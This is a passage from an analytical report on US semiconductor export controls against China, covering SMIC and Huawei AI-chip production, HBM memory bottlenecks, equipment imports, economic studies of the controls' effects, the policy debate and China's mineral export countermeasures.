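At these rates, Epoch AI's 430,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 72,000 wafers and its 1.07 million Ascend 950s about 54,000. That is roughly 10,000 wafers a month, or less if some of the 910Cs contain TSMC dies. If Huawei needs 50 million phone processors a year, to use a round number, those would take about 13,000 more wafers a month. Together, the AI and phone processors would use about half of the 45,000 wafers a month that SMIC was thought to have capacity for at the end of 2025. If the yield on the 910C's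 die were only 10%, the AI processors would still need fewer than 20,000 wafers a month.

Wccftech makes the same calculation in reverse and finds that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield could produce 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, or 300,000 if a quarter of them fail in packaging. The lower figure would be 3.6 million a year, more than twice the highest detailed estimate for 2026, so poor yield does not explain why there are so few Huawei processors, although it does make them expensive.

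Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished product, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. Processors from wafers that SMIC started in the summer of 2026 may therefore not be sold until 2027. SMIC's engineers also wait longer to learn whether a change to the process improved the yield.

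### High-bandwidth memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) best explains why Huawei sells fewer processors than the dies SMIC could make would allow. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies accumulated. The stockpile supported Ascend production through 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

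ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is the company most likely to replace China's imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It is China's largest maker of DRAM, from which HBM is built. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only about 5,000 of that for HBM. It forecasts that the HBM figure will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

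CXMT acquired some of its know-how legally. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and its managers have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led development work at Qimonda and its predecessors. Wang and colleagues think his experience mattered more than the patents, because he could tell CXMT's engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep. Other transfers are in dispute. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

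None of this gave CXMT experience in stacking. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its HBM dies work and that 70% of eight-die stacks made from good dies survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If every die in a stack carries the same risk, a 70% assembly yield implies a success rate of about 96% per die, and only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM, and a global memory shortage pushed the company's operating margin to about 70% in early 2026. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. The government can press CXMT to make more HBM, and Wang and colleagues assume it will.

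Recent reports disagree about how far CXMT has come. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell processors. In late October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) described production as still planned, with yields of 20% to 30%. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026.

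Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly channelled HBM to China, assuming that this revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". Higher prices or ordinary new customers could also have raised the distributors' revenue.

Lithography also remains a constraint, but it affects China's AI chips differently from memory. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names both lithography equipment and memory as hard bottlenecks, and a Chinese analyst quoted by Tao points to the most advanced lithography machines. The lack of EUV makes SMIC's chips less dense and more expensive, which limits what each processor can do, while HBM currently limits how many processors Huawei can finish. Epoch AI expects this HBM limit to change by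 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

### Computing power compared with Nvidia's

Analysts compare processors by converting them into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. They divide the number of calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. The Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and the 910C as about three quarters.

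Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, and that Nvidia's 5.9 million, which TSMC makes, equal 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the range of uncertainty. McGuire used the two companies' published plans and simpler assumptions about volume, and got under 3% in the median case and about 4% in the high case. The number of Ascend processors Huawei makes is disputed, but even if it were twice Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would have less than 8% of Nvidia's output.

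China makes a smaller share on its own. About 990,000 processors remain after excluding the 910Cs, which depend on foreign memory and may contain TSMC dies, and the 950s that use smuggled memory. They are equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or a little over 2% of Nvidia's output. Those with Chinese HBM are equivalent to only about 0.5% of that output.

These percentages are based on the chips' specifications. According to McGuire, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, which is worse than its specifications suggest. Epoch AI also expects the real gap to be wider because Huawei's software is less mature. But Huawei compares better with Nvidia on work limited by memory speed. Its processors with Chinese HBM would have 1.4% of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.

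### Foreign and Chinese machines

China bought more foreign chipmaking equipment after each of the first rounds of controls than before them. ASML's accounts show the pattern for lithography:

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | New controls that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | American rules on advanced plants, October |
| 2023 | 29% | Japanese rules, July; Dutch rules, September |
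| 2024 | 41% | More Dutch rules, September; more American rules, December |
| 2025 | 33% | Dutch rules on measuring equipment, April |

ASML could ship some of its restricted immersion machines to China until the end of 2023, and customs data show a rush before that deadline. In December 2023, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. Some of the growth came from ASML filling a backlog of Chinese orders when customers elsewhere delayed theirs, rather than from stockpiling.

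The US House committee on China reported in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and that China provided 39% of their combined revenue. The total supports the committee's case for countrywide bans, but most of these sales were legal and many of the machines went to plants that make older chips. Toolmakers also usually report sales by location, so their figures for China can include sales to foreign-owned plants such as TSMC's in Nanjing.

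Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months later or never, which gave Chinese companies time to place rush orders. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, which didn't happen that year. A tool counts as a sale when the supplier ships it but adds no capacity until a factory installs it, so imports can fall while production rises for several years.

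Purchases have since shifted towards equipment that export controls don't cover. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that bond dies without solder, and Huawei needs these machines for stacked processors. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese toolmakers are also gaining ground. Their share of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers buy rose from 25% in 2024 to about 35% in 2025, according to trade press estimates. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the authorities were requiring at least half the equipment in new capacity to be Chinese-made. The Chinese share varies by type of equipment. Naura and other Chinese companies sell machines for etching, cleaning and depositing films, but China still buys nearly all its advanced lithography machines from abroad. Estimates also depend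 on whether they are based on the number of machines or their value, since one ASML scanner costs as much as many cleaning tools.

According to Ma, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese lithography company, says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines and are available over 92% of the time. These figures are for "dry" machines, which, unlike immersion machines, have no water between lens and wafer. Even in theory, half the distance between lines printed in a single exposure can't be less than about 48 nm on a dry machine, compared with about 36 nm on an immersion machine. Dry machines can print the coarser layers of an advanced chip, which frees ASML's machines for the finer ones.

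SMIC began testing a Chinese-made immersion machine in September 2025, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The machine is meant to make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning. To replace ASML's scanners, it would have to align dozens of layers accurately on thousands of wafers a day, and any loss of accuracy would lower an already poor yield.

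## What studies find about whether the controls work

American officials want export controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers, and keep American and allied companies ahead. Evidence on whether the controls work is mixed because it concerns different goals. Huawei can't get enough memory for its AI processors, which suggests that the controls work, but Chinese toolmakers supply a growing share of China's chip factories, which suggests that they fail.

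A control can serve one of these goals and harm another. If the US government lets Nvidia sell a processor in China, Chinese developers get more computing power, but Nvidia earns money for research and SMIC loses orders that would have given it practice. The rule that shuts Chinese designers out of TSMC's advanced processes leaves them with less computing power now, but some may take their designs to SMIC. Limits on chipmaking machines slow SMIC, but they also give Chinese toolmakers customers who would once have bought from abroad.

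### What American suppliers lost

Most studies of the controls compare the changes in two groups:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

If revenue fell by 3% at companies that lost Chinese customers and rose by 5% at similar companies that did not, the estimated effect of the controls is −8 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if revenue in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the controls.

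In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues applied the method to American suppliers. They compared 156 companies that sold to Chinese organisations on US export control lists with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industries. After a customer was listed, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. The suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, probably for fear that these would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, they did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

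In the 20 days after a listing, suppliers' shares fell 2.5% further than general market movements would predict. The average supplier had a one-off loss of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. That total is about 3% of Nvidia's market value in early 2026.

The data cover many industries and end around 2023, before most of the AI boom. A chip designer with more orders than TSMC can fill may now lose little by not selling to China, because other customers will take the chips. Toolmakers are less protected from losing Chinese sales, since the five largest earned 39% of their revenue in China in 2024. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

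### What happened to listed Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. All three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They found that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies shrank but mostly seemed able to survive.

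The finding on survival is weak because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing, so any that collapsed quickly are missing. The economists also could not tell whether a company had moved part of its business to a new firm, which would make the loss look larger than it was.

The 58% also does not apply to SMIC. The average listed company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before its listing. SMIC's revenue more than doubled in the five years after its listing, from $3.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Customers who want to avoid a small listed company can often buy from an unlisted competitor, but Chinese designers who need a domestic 7 nm process have few alternatives to SMIC. The losses of listed companies also overstate the loss to China, because some of the revenue moved to other Chinese companies.

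### Research and patents

The best evidence that controls encourage Chinese research comes from a much older rule, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese importers of products in the 59 controlled categories with importers of products in the 18 that were removed, and also compares the Chinese suppliers of each group.

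| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' research spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to controlled products | +361% |

The figure for Chinese suppliers is the closest evidence on how toolmakers might respond to today's controls. But the increase was from a low base, and the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. A patent application also doesn't show that a supplier can build a machine that runs reliably in a factory.

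Officials considered military use, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold the same goods when they chose the 18 products, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. The 2007 rule was also far narrower than the current ones. Most importers could still buy other American technology for their research, whereas SMIC needs a licence for nearly all of it.

Albertson and colleagues cite four newer papers that find more innovation, patents or research intensity at companies on the Entity List. Research intensity is a misleading measure here because it is research spending divided by sales. If a company's sales fall by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity more than doubles.

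Patents also give some evidence on how knowledge crosses borders. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields. Chinese applications abroad fell too. American companies are probably filing less in China because they expect less business there. This probably doesn't reduce the published knowledge that reaches China, since engineers there can read American patents online.

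### Equipment from other countries

*Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission study by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), tracked monthly exports of 32 product categories, including chips and the machines that make them, from January 2017 to August 2024. It compared products under American controls with other products, and exports to China with exports elsewhere. It found that American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but American equipment exports did not change significantly.

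Other exporters' equipment sales to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Taiwan was the exception. Its equipment sales fell by 38% and its chip sales by 26%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

The size of the increase is uncertain. A stricter comparison that allows for changes in Chinese demand reduces it from 66% to 37%. Chinese companies also bought early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to add their own controls, and the data end too soon to show how far sales fell afterwards. Still, the results fit Crosignani and colleagues' finding that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies gained revenue. American controls on machines had much less effect on Chinese chipmaking while allied companies could fill the orders.

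### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Beijing had set up its Big Fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 programme aimed to have domestic companies supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025. So a new factory or patent may be a response to the controls or the result of older plans.

The studies deal with this problem by comparing companies or products that all faced the same Chinese policies. But the comparison groups react to the controls too. An unlisted company may stockpile American machines or switch to Chinese ones because it expects to be listed next. The method can then measure how listed companies differ from unlisted ones, but not how the controls changed the country as a whole.

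SMIC has no comparison group, so its production dates are not enough to determine how much the controls delayed it. It was about four years behind TSMC at 28 nm and 14 nm, and its processes have been about five years behind since 2023. If SMIC would otherwise have stayed four years behind, the controls set it back about a year. If it would have begun to catch up with the EUV machine it ordered in 2018, they set it back more.

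China's share of world chip production is also a poor test of the controls, because it includes older chips, which the controls were not meant to stop. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in that share, and attributed a sharp rise in 2023 to factories planned years earlier.

### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls assume that computing power limits AI. Critics point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose model rivalled OpenAI's in early 2025 despite the controls. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models. Supporters can reply that more efficient methods also help competitors with more processors, and that developers need computing power to run experiments and serve users as well as to train models.

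AI already helps to build new AI models and may eventually do so without people. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces much of the American dispute over the controls to the question of whether that change would be sudden or gradual. Even a brief lead in computing power could matter a great deal if the change is sudden and gives the leader a decisive advantage. If its effects come gradually, a temporary lead is worth less and the cost of lost sales matters more.

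The case for controlling machines also depends on SMIC being unable to match TSMC without foreign tools. SMIC has made 7 nm chips, going beyond the 10 nm level that an American official called a red line in 2020, but it used ASML's scanners and other foreign machines, so the chips do not show what it could do with Chinese tools alone. Joanna Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, told Electronics360 that equipment controls had hindered China's progress in wafer manufacturing and advanced packaging. A stronger objection to the controls is that machines already in China can run for years, which gives Chinese toolmakers time to replace them. Supporters can answer that TSMC will keep improving during those years, and that China may not have a commercial EUV machine until the late 2030s.

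The rules have also often failed in practice. Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies, and smugglers brought memory into China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused an investigation of the company after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026.

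The US government has also loosened some of its rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a recent policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled processors from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Supporters reply that poor enforcement is a reason to improve the controls, not to drop them. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 the United States will have 6 times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use. It estimates that this would rise to 12 times if the United States strictly enforced the controls and stopped granting licences for Nvidia's H200 processor.

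Finally, the gain from the controls has to exceed the lost sales and the damage from Chinese retaliation. This premise has the least evidence, because none of these studies estimates the value of national security. Critics can cite the $130 billion fall in suppliers' share value and the research that lost revenue would have paid for. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a published debate, includes a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, that it matters whether American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, not whether they miss a sale to Huawei. That reply works only if the controls also stop foreign competitors from making the sale, and the rise in European and Japanese equipment exports shows that for several years they did not.

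### The claim that controls backfire

Some critics argue that the controls strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds that they reduce the revenue that pays for American research. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes Chinese factories "designing out" American machines, which means planning production lines that don't need them.

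The claim depends first on controls giving Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic suppliers, and there is good evidence that they do. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. According to American Affairs, Huawei now leads a network of roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, including about 30 organisations that work on advanced lithography. A factory that could freely buy the best foreign machine would have less reason to risk lower yields by using an untested Chinese one.

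It is harder to show that China would have moved more slowly without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* offers solar cells as a counterexample. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make them, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. The toolmaker Naura is a leading Chinese supplier to both the solar and chip industries. The example shows that selling freely does not keep China dependent, but not that controls have no effect on how fast China moves. The 2007 study found a response among companies that were all subject to the same government policies.

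The substitutes must also become good enough to matter. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that use of Chinese AI processors is growing and Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share. But buyers with no choice will accept worse products, so market share can rise well before quality does. Chinese memory makers' low yields and the 58% fall in listed companies' revenue suggest that substitution is slow and expensive.

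Some opponents of controls also believe that continued sales would keep China dependent on American technology. The best objection is that Beijing has reportedly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia processors. But smuggling shows that many Chinese developers still want them and will pay extra.

Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough way to test how much a backfire would matter. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

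| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the larger American lead in both columns. In the worst case for strict controls, they would cause Chinese production to grow fast when it would have grown slowly under a looser policy. The American lead in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy, but in 2027 it would still be 12 times under strict controls and 7 times under the looser policy. On these estimates, a backfire could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it would cause a loss only after that.

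### China's limits on mineral exports

China has responded to American export controls with its own. In *Tech War 2.0*, a paper for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Teer (2025) describes how China introduced export controls on critical minerals in stages between August 2023 and April 2025, then used them to cut supplies to the United States and most other countries. Soon afterwards, Trump lowered tariffs, allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 and later its H200 processors to China, and relaxed some other technology restrictions.

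These concessions make the mineral controls China's most effective countermeasure so far. But the chip controls were not the only cause of the concessions. China's April 2025 restrictions followed large American tariffs, and Nvidia was also lobbying for permission to sell. Beijing's much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are more closely linked to the chip controls. Beijing announced them in October 2025, less than two weeks after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. Both governments then suspended these measures.

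China has extended the suspension of its export controls only for short periods, which maintains the threat of reimposing them. On 9 November 2026 it suspended the October 2025 controls for another two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted there calls the suspension a sign of goodwill and says that the controls serve national security, which is also Washington's reason for its chip controls.

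China's controls can backfire too. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Alfaro and other economists, which found that China's 2010 limits on rare earth exports encouraged new supply and more innovation in other countries.

### Who holds which view

American officials have tended to defend the rules they wrote. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary when the 2022 rules came out, said in April 2024 that Chinese technology was years behind and that the controls were working. Controls have support from both parties in Congress. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urge lawmakers to close the loopholes that the administration has protected. They write for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually favours free markets.

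AI companies and chip companies have different interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports tight controls. In Rhodium Group's summary, the company argues that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer processors.

As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, though Nvidia stood to earn revenue from continued sales there. He resigned on 12 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggests that American policy could become stricter without him. René Haas, the head of the chip design company Arm, which also sells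 to Chinese customers, has likewise said that controls force competing technologies to develop.

Equipment makers want to keep their Chinese customers, and the American ones also want foreign competitors to face the same limits. DIGITIMES reports that Applied Materials and ASML kept a low profile at the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, while Chinese suppliers dominated the floor.

Researchers without a product to sell also disagree about whether the controls work, and CSIS has published both sides. Its paper *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) takes a middle position. It argues that controls can delay China, but that lasting American leadership also requires investment at home. The Chinese government calls the controls an abuse of national security. It gains if the US government decides that they are useless, and also if Chinese companies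 decide that foreign suppliers are unreliable.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) appeared three weeks before the October 2022 rules. It warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American companies and might do little damage to Chinese innovation. Company heads and officials made predictions and assessments of their own over the following year:

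| Who and when | Forecast or assessment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaFile, September 2022 | Limits on older equipment would hurt American suppliers and might not slow Chinese innovation much | The five largest toolmakers sold 66% more to China in 2024 than in 2022; SMIC advanced but stayed about five years behind |
| Lam Research, October 2022 | The new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023 | Its sales to China fell from about $5.4 billion to $4.5 billion in the year to June 2023, then rose to $6.3 billion |
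| Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, January 2023 | China would eventually develop the machines it could not buy | China had a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but it had made no chips by August 2026 |
| Jensen Huang, May 2023 | China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones | Huawei did, but its 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's |
| Gina Raimondo, September 2023 | No evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale | SMIC had capacity for an estimated 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, with poor yields on large dies |

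Raimondo's assessment has held up poorly for phone chips and rather better for AI processors. The warnings about American companies were too gloomy in the short run, mainly because Chinese factories rushed to buy the machines they still could. Wennink and Huang were right about the direction of Chinese efforts, but neither gave a date, so almost any progress would seem to confirm their predictions. Lam gave both an amount and a year, but its forecast is still hard to check exactly because nobody knows how much it would have sold to China without the rules.
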